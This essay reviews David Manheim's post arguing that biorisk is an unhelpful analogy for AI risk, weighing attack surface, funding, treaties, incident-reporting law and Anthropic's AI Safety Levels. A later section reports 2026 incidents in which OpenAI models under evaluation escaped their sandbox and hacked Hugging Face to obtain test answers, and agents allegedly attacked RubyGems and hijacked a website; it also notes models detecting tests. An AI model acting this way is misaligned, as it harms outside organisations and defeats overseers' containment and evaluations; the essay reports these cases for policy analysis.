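# David Manheim's "Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk" and its critics

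## What the post claims and what it argues against

Biorisk is the risk of large-scale harm from natural disease, laboratory accidents or biological weapons. AI risk covers the damage AI systems do to society, the careless or deliberate misuse of very capable systems, and the direct danger from AI that acts on its own, including superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field). People who write about AI risk often compare it to biorisk because disease is familiar and governments have decades of experience regulating work with dangerous organisms.

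David Manheim, a policy researcher who works on both risks, objects to the habit of comparing AI risk to biorisk. His *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* is a post of about 800 words, published on 6 May 2024 on LessWrong, a discussion site where AI risk is a staple topic, and the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. He compares biology and AI under three headings: attack surface (all the points at which a threat can harm its target), mitigation (ways of reducing that harm), and standards (rules for reporting problems and working safely). He finds AI in the worse position under each heading.

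The post drew little notice. Its vote score was 4 on LessWrong, where several other posts passed 100 that week, and 22 on the EA Forum. It received four comments on the EA Forum, one of them an automatic summary, and 17 on LessWrong, which together are longer than the post. Some LessWrong commenters disputed the biology, and one objected to the title, arguing that nobody can call an analogy helpful or unhelpful without knowing what point it is meant to support.

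Manheim works on both biological risk and AI risk, so his objection to the analogy does not come from dismissing either danger. He founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) and, according to his Manifund profile, leads its research and policy work. The Technion's profile page, *Dr. David Manheim*, lists research on COVID-19, on the future of pandemic response and monitoring, and on forecasting the risks of AI, which he did at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Council on Strategic Risks and the World Bank. In its mid-year update, ALTER (2026) reported a new paper on an early-detection system for biological threats in Israel and a talk by Manheim on philosophy and AI.

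### Biosafety, biosecurity and the four levels

Biosafety means the rules and practices that prevent accidental exposure to dangerous organisms, or their accidental release, such as when a technician pricks a finger on a contaminated needle. Biosecurity means the measures that prevent theft, deliberate misuse or deliberate release, such as when a technician takes a vial home to sell it. Some measures, such as a locked door, serve both purposes.

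The main American reference on biosafety is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), a manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health. *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI*, by the forum user stepanlos (2023), summarises it for readers interested in AI. More than 200 experts contribute to the manual. It is advisory, although many agencies base their own regulations on it. Its central principle is containment, which means keeping the organism away from laboratory staff, the public and the environment.

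How much containment a laboratory needs depends on five criteria: how readily the organism infects people, how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads, what kind of work the laboratory is doing, and where the organism came from. The answer places the work in one of four biosafety levels (BSL). stepanlos, who disclaims any expertise in biosafety, describes them roughly as follows:

- BSL-1 is for agents that do not cause disease in adults with healthy immune systems.
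- BSL-2 is for agents of moderate risk.
- BSL-3 is for agents that can spread through the air and cause potentially lethal infections. Tuberculosis is an example.
- BSL-4 is for agents that carry a high risk of life-threatening disease through the air and for which no treatment exists.

Each level is a set of working practices, safety equipment and building features. The level depends on the kind of work as well as the organism, so the same organism can call for different precautions in different experiments.

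### What borrowing from the manual looks like

stepanlos published the summary on the EA Forum on 29 June 2023, about ten months before Manheim's post. It is a useful specimen of the practice that Manheim questions, because it goes through the manual part by part and proposes an AI counterpart for nearly every part.

The first measure is containment, which stepanlos takes to mean, for AI, that developers should keep dangerous systems off the market and adopt procedures to prevent leaks of code or of the system itself. The example is a well-intentioned employee who sends a potentially dangerous piece of an AI system over an unencrypted messaging service. This is analogous to a biosafety problem because the release is accidental and involves no theft or sabotage.

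For the risk tiers, stepanlos suggests that infectivity and transmissibility might correspond to a model's ability to copy itself and how fast it does so, and severity to the harm it causes. The kind of work and the origin of the agent have no counterpart. Experts would have to judge how well the criteria translate, and the tiers might come from a scoring system like one in Canadian law.

This translation gives self-copying too much weight because it keeps the importance that spreading has for pathogens. A pathogen that cannot spread is a limited danger to the public, so it makes sense that two of the five criteria cover infection and transmission. But an AI model could do great harm from a single data centre, in the hands of one malicious user, without ever copying itself. A regulator who applied the criteria unchanged would rate that model's risk too low.

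The manual also contains agent summary statements, which are risk assessments of particular known organisms written by scientists, clinicians and biosafety professionals. stepanlos would like similar assessments of particular AI models, perhaps as model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's intended uses and risks. Businesses and the public could then learn how to use a given system safely.

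Finally, the manual recommends a risk assessment in six steps, which laboratories should repeat as their work changes:

1. Identify the hazards of the agent and assess its inherent risk.
2. Identify the hazards of the procedures that staff will carry out with it.
3. Determine the biosafety level.
4. Consult an outside professional or an expert body.
5. Assess how proficient the staff are in safety practices.
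6. Keep reviewing the laboratory's risk management.

stepanlos argues that regulators should require AI developers to review their safety procedures for specific models in the same continual way, because the technology changes so fast. Developers would also monitor how easily their systems could leak. Of all the proposals this one travels best, and the reason is that so little of it is about biology. With "model" in place of "agent", most of the list would suit any hazardous industry. What the laboratories add is a working example: institutions already run a procedure of this kind.

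stepanlos notices two places where the comparison fits poorly. First, laboratory staff have an obvious motive to follow safety guidance because they would be the ones to fall ill. AI developers face no such immediate danger from their systems, so similar guidelines for AI "may need to be legally binding". Second, when data on an organism are scarce, the manual advises stricter safeguards than may turn out to be necessary. Laboratories know what those involve, such as a more protective suit or better ventilation. stepanlos could not say what the equivalent would be in a company that trains AI models, and left the question to future research.

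### The form of the argument

Proposals like these rest on an argument by analogy, an inference that what holds of one thing holds of another because the two are alike in the relevant respect. Its form is simple:

- B has feature C.
- A is like B in the respect that matters for C.
- So A has C.

The manual's advisory status is a good example. Suppose somebody argues that advisory guidance is enough to keep pathogen laboratories safe, that AI companies are like pathogen laboratories because skilled staff in both handle dangerous things, and that advisory guidance is therefore enough for AI companies. The similarity is real, but it doesn't support the conclusion. If advisory guidance works in a laboratory, it works largely because the people who follow it are protecting themselves, and AI companies differ in that respect. A critic could also deny that advisory guidance is enough even for pathogens.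 Manheim gives some support for this when he writes that researchers often ignore the requirements that apply where a danger is only speculative.

The same comparison can also support a different conclusion. Laboratories match their precautions to the danger of the organism. AI models, like organisms, include some that are far more dangerous than others, so AI developers should match their precautions to the danger of the model. The difference in staff motives, which defeated the argument about advisory guidance, does not weaken this one. It would be weakened by evidence that nobody can tell how dangerous a model is before people start using it, because then nobody could assign levels of precaution in time.

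Tiers for AI could be justified even if the analogy to biorisk fails. stepanlos also argues for them on the grounds that developers spend far more on advancing AI than on making it safe, so the safety money should go where the risk is greatest. This argument doesn't depend on whether AI models resemble pathogens.

### The thesis and its two readings

Manheim grants that comparisons are often useful, but argues that for biorisk and AI risk, "the disanalogies are much more compelling than the analogies". He writes that comparison "can still be useful as an analytic tool", provided that people remember how much the many differences limit the lessons they can carry directly from biorisk to AI. In his conclusion, he calls the disanalogies "a reminder and a caution against analogizing", but adds that they are not on their own a reason to reject parallel approaches in the two fields. He sets aside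 the ways in which the two risks interact as an important but different topic.

All three of Manheim's comparisons support the conclusion that likening AI to a pathogen may make the risk seem more manageable than it is. He argues that humanity has evolved bodily defences, funded institutions, and rules that mostly work when people follow them to protect it against disease, but has little of the kind against AI. His complaint is nearly the opposite of one made by some sceptics, who think that comparisons to viruses and bombs make software sound more frightening than it is.

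Manheim writes that researchers have compared the two risks extensively and that the comparisons have "directly inspired policies", but he doesn't name the research or the policies in his text. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has one such policy in its AI Safety Levels. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the third level is meant to parallel the risks of a BSL-3 laboratory.

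The comparison is also common in speech. *Against most AI risk analogies* (Matthew Barnett, January 2024) lists AI comparisons, including a remark by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, that AI is like "an engineered virus", which becomes increasingly hard to contain once it gets out. Carlsmith at least specifies how he thinks the two are alike. In the LessWrong comments, Manheim most strongly opposes claims that include no specific similarity, or almost none, such as "AI poses uncontrollable risks like pathogens do" and "AI needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are". He complains that people have drawn such analogies very poorly and that the result is sloppy thinking.

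Manheim's claim can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, biorisk is a poor guide to AI risk overall, and people trying to understand or regulate AI should look elsewhere. The title suggests this reading, as does the phrase "much more compelling", which implies that someone has weighed all the similarities against all the differences. On the weak reading, people should check the relevant differences before borrowing anything from biosafety or biosecurity. The post's conclusion fits only the weak reading, since anyone who had shown biorisk to be a poor guide overall would have some reason to distrust parallel approaches in general. Manheim's replies mostly fit the weak reading too. He accepts comparisons that state what the two risks have in common, and he offered to change the title to say that biorisk is "often" an unhelpful analogy.

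The weak reading holds if some differences between pathogens and AI are large and people who use the analogy tend to overlook them. The strong reading holds only if the three comparisons are accurate, they are a fair sample of how the two risks compare, and the differences they identify matter for most uses of the analogy. An error about immunology or treaty law would therefore damage the strong reading considerably but the weak one very little.

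The two readings also lead to different verdicts on the 2023 summary of the manual. On the strong reading, stepanlos picked the wrong field to learn from, while on the weak reading the exercise was reasonable, but its proposals vary in quality. When stepanlos suggests that AI guidelines may need legal force, he has noticed a difference between the fields and adjusted for it, as Manheim asks. He should have made the same check before suggesting that self-copying stand in for infectivity, but did not.

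## Attack surface: what each danger can reach

The strong reading of Manheim's thesis requires all three of his comparisons to be accurate. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* opens with a comparison of attack surface, a computer security term for the points where an attacker could get into a system. A server with a single login page has a small attack surface, while a company whose staff open email from strangers on laptops connected to the payroll has a large one.

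Manheim argues that pathogens, both natural and artificial, have a fairly well-defined attack surface, which is their hosts' bodies. Human bodies hardly change, are heavily researched, and have evolved over eons to be more or less defensible. He adds that people increasingly understand how to fight pathogens.

AI, by contrast, has a "near unlimited" attack surface. Manheim's list includes computer systems, which he calls deeply insecure but increasingly vital; infrastructure and economies, whose interconnections are poorly understood; and courts, governments and social life. He thinks few of these are known to be robust, that they can fail in many ways, and that nobody adapted or built them to resist attack.

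The AI list also includes human bodies, so AI's attack surface is larger by definition. That alone is little evidence of which danger is worse, since a pathogen that reaches only bodies can still kill millions of people. Pandemics also cause damage beyond the body, as when COVID-19 closed schools and disrupted supply chains. If "attack surface" meant everything a threat can end up damaging, a pandemic's would be large too.

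Manheim's contrast works better if "attack surface" refers to points of entry. A pathogen has to infect a host before it can disrupt anything else, so a society that prevents infections also protects its schools and supply chains. No single barrier protects against AI in this way. A bank that stops an AI system from emptying accounts doesn't stop another system from shutting down a power station or deceiving voters.

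### Crops and ecosystems

One LessWrong commenter called Manheim's claim "certainly not true" because pathogens can also target agriculture and ecosystems. Manheim replied that he didn't see the disagreement. Pathogens have many kinds of host, but he thinks the non-human hosts, like humans, are generally static, well adapted and increasingly understood by researchers.

This reply preserves the part of the claim that matters most for the comparison with AI, which is that pathogens can infect only living hosts. Their attack surface is wider than the human body, since wheat rust infects wheat, but it doesn't include institutions such as banks.

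The reply is weaker on adaptation. Breeders select crops largely for yield, and farmers plant large areas with nearly identical plants, so a pathogen that overcomes one plant can often overcome the whole field. In Ireland in the 1840s, a blight new to Europe destroyed the potatoes that much of the population depended on, and about a million people died.

According to *Engineered plant pandemics and societal collapse risk*, an EA Forum post, preventing an engineered plant pandemic would probably resemble preventing a human one, but responding to it would have to be very different. The writer worries that mass starvation could cause societies to collapse, but finds human extinction less plausible because plants are so genetically diverse that one virus is unlikely to destroy enough species.

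### Evolved defences and mirror bacteria

Even for human bodies, "eons of adaptation" is less reassuring than it sounds, because pathogens adapt too, and much faster. *Innate Immunity*, a LessWrong post, reports that *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, can reproduce in as little as 20 minutes, although 10 to 40 hours is more typical in its natural habitat. It also reports that the chance of a mutation at any one site in the genome is about the same as in humans. At the typical rate, the bacteria go through roughly 5,500 to 22,000 generations in one 25-year human generation.

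Bodies can resist attackers like that partly because they are less static than Manheim suggests. A person's genes barely change over a lifetime, but the immune system can produce new antibodies within a week or two of an infection and may keep the ability to make them for years. People are also born with defences that respond to molecular features microbes can't easily change, such as the materials of a bacterial cell wall.

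Mirror bacteria are a hard case for the claim that bodies are well adapted. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same forms, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that it might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences depend on the shapes of molecules. They urged researchers not to create one.

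Later assessments treat the danger as serious, but its size remains uncertain because nobody can test an organism that does not exist. One biosecurity specialist estimates that releasing a mirror bacterium would have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

The warning came seven months after Manheim's post, and neither he nor his LessWrong commenters discuss mirror bacteria. If the scientists are right, the body would still be the point of entry, but its evolutionary history would protect it much less, because the ancestors of today's hosts had no such organism to adapt to. Manheim's claim about adaptation would then hold for natural pathogens and their close relatives, but not for every artificial one. The case fits his claim about understanding better, since scientists knew enough about immunity to notice the gap years before anyone was likely to be able to exploit it.

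Manheim also underrates the defences on the AI side. Banks, courts and elections have faced human fraud for centuries, and people have responded with audits, cross-examination and recounts. These safeguards are designed for attackers who work at human speed and in human numbers, just as immune defences are adapted to molecules of the usual handedness. Engineers can also change the systems they defend, which nobody can do with the human lung. A software company can often repair a flaw within days.

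Bodies and institutions both resist familiar attackers, and both could fail against a new kind. But radically new pathogens are rare, while AI companies release more capable models every few months, so the people who run a court or a power grid have little time to adapt to one before the next arrives.

### Immunology and the testing of AI

Another LessWrong commenter, who had worked with immunology to some extent more than ten years earlier, objected to describing it as "well-understood". The commenter conceded that "increasingly" made the sentence technically true, since the field now has models it once lacked, but said the answer to most practical questions was still "it depends", often on things nobody knew.

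The commenter's example was a new peptide vaccine, which would contain a short chain of amino acids from the surface of a virus so that the immune system learns to attack the virus. If the peptide resembles something in the patient's own body, the immune system might attack that too, which immunologists call cross-reactivity. The commenter expected an immunologist to refuse to predict whether a given peptide would cause cross-reactivity, and to recommend laboratory tests followed by trials.

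Manheim agreed that immunology has no exact models like those in physics, but argued that this doesn't make it poorly understood, because researchers have "gold-standard methods" for finding the answer, even if they are very expensive. He also thought experts could say whether cross-reactivity was likely, and that they mostly avoid saying so because their profession discourages confidence without tests. He cited predictive models as evidence, including one by Zhang and colleagues that he described as 70% accurate. He said such models help narrow the search, but tests and trials must still follow.

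In a made-up example, 50 out of 1,000 candidate peptides would cross-react, and a model correctly classifies 70% of the dangerous ones and 70% of the harmless ones. It clears 680 peptides, of which 15 are dangerous, so choosing from the cleared group cuts the risk of picking a dangerous one from 5% to about 2%. That helps a laboratory decide what to test first, but the remaining risk is far too high for injecting healthy people, and the model also rejects 285 harmless candidates. The commenter is right that prediction in immunology is poor, and Manheim is right that researchers have a dependable way to find out whether a peptide is dangerous.

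Manheim then contrasts this with AI, where he says nobody can verify that a system works or is safe without deploying it, and where even deployment reveals little about later misuse. Taken literally, that claim is too strong. By 2026, leading developers and government institutes routinely test major models before release, and they can discover that a model helps with cyberattacks or deceives its users. A company can then add safeguards or delay the release.

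These tests are much better at finding danger than at ruling it out. Testers try a small fraction of what millions of users will ask for, and users connect models to tools that the testers never tried. Some models also detect when they are being tested, which a peptide can't do, so their good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

Vaccine trials also involve deployment. A large trial gives the vaccine to tens of thousands of people before regulators approve it for everyone else, much as an AI company might give a model to a limited group of users first. Regulators learn more from the vaccine trial because the volunteers' bodies work in much the same way as everyone else's. This is the best support for Manheim's emphasis on static targets. Researchers can apply what they learn from a sample of bodies for decades, while a test of an AI model is a weaker guide to the next model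 or to the same model with new tools. Misuse adds to this difference, since a criminal can use a safe model to cause harm but can do very little with a safe vaccine.

### How many routes matter

In a separate EA Forum discussion, Manheim gave another reason why the breadth of AI's attack surface matters. He argued that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with human interests, could cause catastrophe through any one of many routes. In his view, humanity is vulnerable in so many ways that "patching one route seems irrelevant", and the method would not be the limiting factor for such a system.

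Another participant thought that AI could do harm in many ways, but that in the near and medium term only biological weapons gave it a decent chance of causing human extinction. This participant had studied molecular nanotechnology, which some people propose as an alternative, and judged it to be at least 60 years away. They also thought nuclear war would be difficult to cause because launch procedures require many people to cooperate.

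The disagreement matters for defence because closing one route helps much more when that route carries most of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten independent routes each have a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and closing one route lowers it only to about 37%. If instead one route has a 35% chance and the other nine have 0.5% each, the total is about 38%, but closing the main route lowers it to about 4%. Manheim's advice fits the first case, and the other participant's view is closer to the second.

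How capable the AI is largely determines which case is closer to the truth. The other participant did not believe in intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability. Manheim was thinking of systems that could gather almost unlimited resources and switch to another plan when one failed. His phrase "near unlimited" fits such a system much better than a model that can exploit only a few weaknesses. The attack surface for lesser harms, such as theft, fraud or a blackout, is already wide without superintelligence.

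Pathogens are easier to defend against because they all have to get into hosts. Manheim relied on this in comments on a 2023 essay about AI catastrophes, which warned that an engineered pandemic could involve highly novel strains. He replied that the defences would be much the same as for other pandemics: early detection, quarantine, contact tracing and rapid vaccine production. These measures target how a disease spreads, so they can work whoever designed it. They would be less useful against a crop disease, or against a mirror bacterium that had become established in the environment.

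### Cybersecurity as a closer comparison

If biorisk is a poor analogy because bodies are such unusual targets, cybersecurity may offer better lessons about AI. A commenter on the EA Forum version of the post compared cybersecurity with biosecurity instead. The commenter often saw parallels between attacks on computers and problems such as DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has requested a dangerous sequence. After reading Manheim, the commenter thought that cybersecurity and biosecurity had more in common than biorisk and AI risk do. The two fields sometimes overlap directly, since the sequences are digital files that somebody could steal.

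Manheim agreed that some specific aspects of biorisk, cybersecurity and AI risk can be usefully compared. Controlling a biological risk requires cybersecurity when it depends on keeping information secret, and an AI company needs cybersecurity to stop its model weights from leaking. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) He also accepted that many of the differences between biorisk and AI risk don't exist between cybersecurity and AI risk. He was less sure that cybersecurity was a good general analogy for biorisk, and had heard that computer security specialists often dislike the comparison between computer viruses and biological ones.

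His concession makes sense given what he says about attack surface. Computer networks are artificial, change constantly and contain flaws that their owners don't know about, and the same is true of much of what AI could attack. Security teams already assume that some intruders will get in, so they limit what each account can do and watch for unusual activity. AI developers can apply both precautions to an AI agent without deciding whether it resembles a virus.

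Cybersecurity also leaves out a lot, because its specialists mostly protect computers and data. They do deal with some deception, such as a criminal tricking an employee into revealing a password. But an AI system that floods a court with plausible false evidence, or persuades voters of something untrue, may not need to break into anything.

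## Institutions: money, treaties, standards and incident reports

Manheim's other two comparisons, mitigation and standards, are about institutions. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* he pairs each claim about biology with a claim about AI:

| | Biology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Tens of trillions of dollars a year for global health | At best a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and no more than a few thousand people |
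| Accidents | Decades of effort have greatly reduced the rate in laboratories | Most systems have accidental bad effects, and the risk is growing faster than the response |
| International law | A ban on biological weapons, with a few small, failed breaches in recent decades | No ban on dangerous development or misuse |
| Reporting | Mandatory disease reporting to well-known bodies | No clarity about what to report, and nobody to report it to |
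| Working rules | Clear standards that mostly work when people follow them | No standards for developing risky new systems |

Manheim's claims describe the world of May 2024. Several of them overstate the strength of biology's institutions. His claims about AI were more accurate, but governments have since created some of what he found missing.

### Money and people

"Tens of trillions" is too high. The World Health Organization's estimates of global health spending for the early 2020s come to roughly $10 trillion a year, about a tenth of world economic output. Most of that pays for ordinary care, such as insulin and hip replacements, but Manheim argues that governments can redirect it in an emergency, as happened when hospitals cancelled operations to make room for COVID-19 patients.

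A bigger problem is that his figure for biology covers whole health systems, while his figure for AI covers only people who work specifically on AI risk. An equally broad figure for AI would include bank fraud teams, corporate security departments and much of the court system. He could instead have limited the biology figure to specialists such as biosafety officers and pandemic planners, which would leave out nearly every doctor. Ten trillion dollars is more than 300,000 times thirty million, and most of that ratio comes from the mismatch in scope. Specialists in biological risk may still be much better funded than specialists in AI risk, but these figures don't measure the difference.

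The two AI figures are also hard to reconcile. If 3,000 people shared $50 million, each would get less than $17,000 a year. Either the true number of people was far below Manheim's upper limit of a few thousand, or many of them drew salaries that he left out, perhaps from AI companies. He doesn't explain how he arrived at either figure.

### Laboratory accidents and the weapons treaty

Manheim gives no figures for the fall in laboratory accidents. Calculating a worldwide rate would require the number of accidents and the hours people spend working with pathogens, and nobody collects either globally. Better equipment and training have very probably made the work safer, but the size of the improvement is a guess. Manheim accepts that serious accidents still happen. In 2003 and 2004, researchers caught SARS in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China, and in the Chinese case the infection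 spread to people outside the laboratory.

Manheim's claim about AI accidents uses a different measure. He writes that accidental negative impacts of current systems are "more common than not", which seems to mean that most AI systems do some unintended harm. Most laboratories would also do badly by that standard, since probably few have gone decades without a spill or needle injury.

The treaty claim is the weakest of the biological claims. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979, anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 60 people.

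Manheim may have meant only the decades since the Soviet collapse. Even in that period, the US State Department has concluded in recent annual compliance reports that Russia and North Korea maintain offensive programmes, which both deny. The convention has no inspectors who could settle the matter. His description better fits terrorists such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried and failed to spread anthrax in 1993. But the convention binds governments, so a cult's failure is weak evidence of whether they comply.

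The ban on biological weapons is still worth having, because a government that wants them has to hide them and can't openly threaten to use them. AI has nothing comparable. But the ban is weakly enforced despite the strong norm behind it, and a similar treaty for AI would probably have the same weakness unless it provided for inspections.

### The new duty to report AI incidents

Manheim's statement that nobody was in place to receive reports of AI incidents is out of date, because two laws now name a recipient. Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

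His other complaint, that it is unclear what people should report, has held up much better. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from a research institute on law and AI, explains the difficulty in Europe. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
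- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as a program that screens job applicants. They added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, but did not change the definition. As a result, an AI model could break into a company's servers and copy its secrets without clearly causing any of the four outcomes, because "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

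The Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines under which serious incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, contains similar wording. LawAI finds this reading persuasive because the duty is meant to keep regulators informed about dangerous models, but neither document binds a court.

California's SB 53 sets a still higher threshold for reporting. Three of its four categories of critical safety incident apply only after physical harm has happened. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if somebody dies or is injured. The category for catastrophic harm starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which LawAI thinks no developer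 can judge with confidence. The report needs only the date, a few plain sentences on what happened, the developer's reasons for treating it as reportable, and a note on whether the company was using the model internally.

### Hugging Face and RubyGems

Two incidents in 2026 tested these definitions. In the first, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to see their full ability. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were supposed to work in an isolated environment but found a way onto the open internet, guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them.

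The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes what OpenAI's technical report later disclosed. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, and the breach followed in July.

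This looks a lot like a laboratory accident. Researchers were deliberately studying something dangerous, it escaped containment, and nobody stopped the work after the first warnings. A laboratory that found its pathogen outside containment would be expected to halt the experiment before doing anything else. An AI company could adopt the same rule whether or not its models resemble pathogens in other ways.

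OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but the law may not have clearly required it to. The AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting it.

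Outsiders first connected OpenAI with the second incident. On 11 May 2026, somebody flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of malicious packages. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that the maintainers had to suspend new account registrations. Four months after the attack, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, traced the packages to what they believed were internal OpenAI agents, some of which had tried to steal users' credentials. They worked only from the public packages and had no access to the agents' records.

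OpenAI said that its agents used the library for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the allegation that they tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

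In a third incident, in May, OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it as a message board. Euractiv reports that OpenAI didn't notify the AI Office, but The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had received an incident report from the company. The spokesperson may have been talking about Hugging Face.

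The European Commission gained new powers to oversee AI providers in August. By mid-October, it was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In the United States, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

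### Which differences can policy remove?

Some differences between biorisk and AI risk come from the nature of pathogens and AI systems. A pathogen has to infect a living host, while an AI system can do harm through a bank or a power grid, and no law can change that. Other differences exist only because of what governments have or haven't done. For example, an office in Brussels now receives reports about dangerous models, but none did in May 2024.

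Manheim lists both sorts together, but they have very different consequences for anyone who wants to learn from biology. Suppose a minister proposes an AI reporting system modelled on disease reporting, and a critic replies that the analogy fails because AI has no reporting system. That lack is the problem the minister is trying to solve, and a missing institution can be a reason to copy one that works elsewhere.

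This holds only if the institution would work once copied. Sometimes an institution is missing because of a lasting difference, and a copy will fail. So the critic should look for a reason why AI incidents are harder to report than outbreaks.

A doctor who reports a case of measles is reporting somebody else's illness, but an AI company that reports an escaped model is reporting its own failure to a regulator that might punish it. LawAI therefore suggests an approach similar to aviation's, where people who report incidents can be protected from sanctions. Measles also has visible symptoms that other doctors can recognise, whereas RubyGems' maintainers could see that they were under attack but couldn't tell from the attack itself whose agents were responsible.

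Governments that report outbreaks are closer to the AI company's position, because they risk losing trade and tourism. Until 2007, the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, required governments to notify the World Health Organization only of cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS was new when it appeared in China in late 2002, so it wasn't on the list, and the Chinese government concealed the scale of the outbreak for months.

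Under new rules that governments agreed on in 2005, a country must assess whether an unusual health event has a serious impact, is unexpected, could spread across borders, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If any two of these are true, the country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. The rules can therefore cover a disease that nobody has seen before.

The EU's definition of a serious incident has much the same flaw as the old disease list, since its drafters didn't foresee a model that attacks other people's computers. But the four questions would need adapting, because they rely on the reporting party's judgement, and a company has a commercial reason to judge that nothing serious has happened. For California, LawAI recommends a list of events that anybody can recognise, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack,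 which developers would have to report even if no harm resulted. Officials could add to the list without a new law. Developers would also have to report near misses and anything else they thought important for public safety. This keeps the 2005 reform's ability to deal with surprises while depending less on the company's honesty.

### AI Safety Levels

AI companies have already borrowed from biosafety, and the best-documented case is Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL). Anthropic (2023) modelled them loosely on the US biosafety levels in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks:

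- ASL-1 was for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program.
- ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at this level.
- ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could to some degree act on their own.
- ASL-4 and above were left for later.

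Each level required stronger protection against theft of the model and stronger safeguards on its use. If Anthropic couldn't meet the requirements for a level, it would pause training or delay the release.

The two systems assign their tiers differently. Biosafety experts usually start with a known organism. They have records of how it infects people and how many it kills, and a laboratory can look up the recommended precautions before it orders a sample. An AI company has to train a model before it can measure what the model can do, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. The 2023 policy required testers to consider what a model could do after additional training that cost up to 1% as much as the original training. Anthropic itself noted that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while its own higher levels were for systems that nobody had built.

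The comparison works better in another respect. BSL-4 is for dangerous organisms that have no treatment, so an organism's level depends partly on the medicine available. Anthropic likewise allowed for moving a model from ASL-3 down to ASL-2 if society's defences improved.

Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Governments have started to require leading developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Manheim's claim that AI has no required standards is therefore no longer quite right, but each company still largely writes its own standards.

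Anthropic moved away from the levels in stages. In October 2024 it stopped using "ASL" for models and kept it for sets of safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level in advance, because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Of all the changes, this comes closest to a criticism of the design borrowed from biosafety. A sealed laboratory protects the public from an organism whether the danger is how easily it spreads or how often it kills. AI safeguards are more specialised. Strong protection against theft, for example, does not stop a customer from misusing the model.

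The company did put the third level into practice, activating ASL-3 safeguards for some models in May 2025. Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite, for which Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so the thresholds hadn't prompted governments to act as the company had hoped.
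- The safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to provide alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

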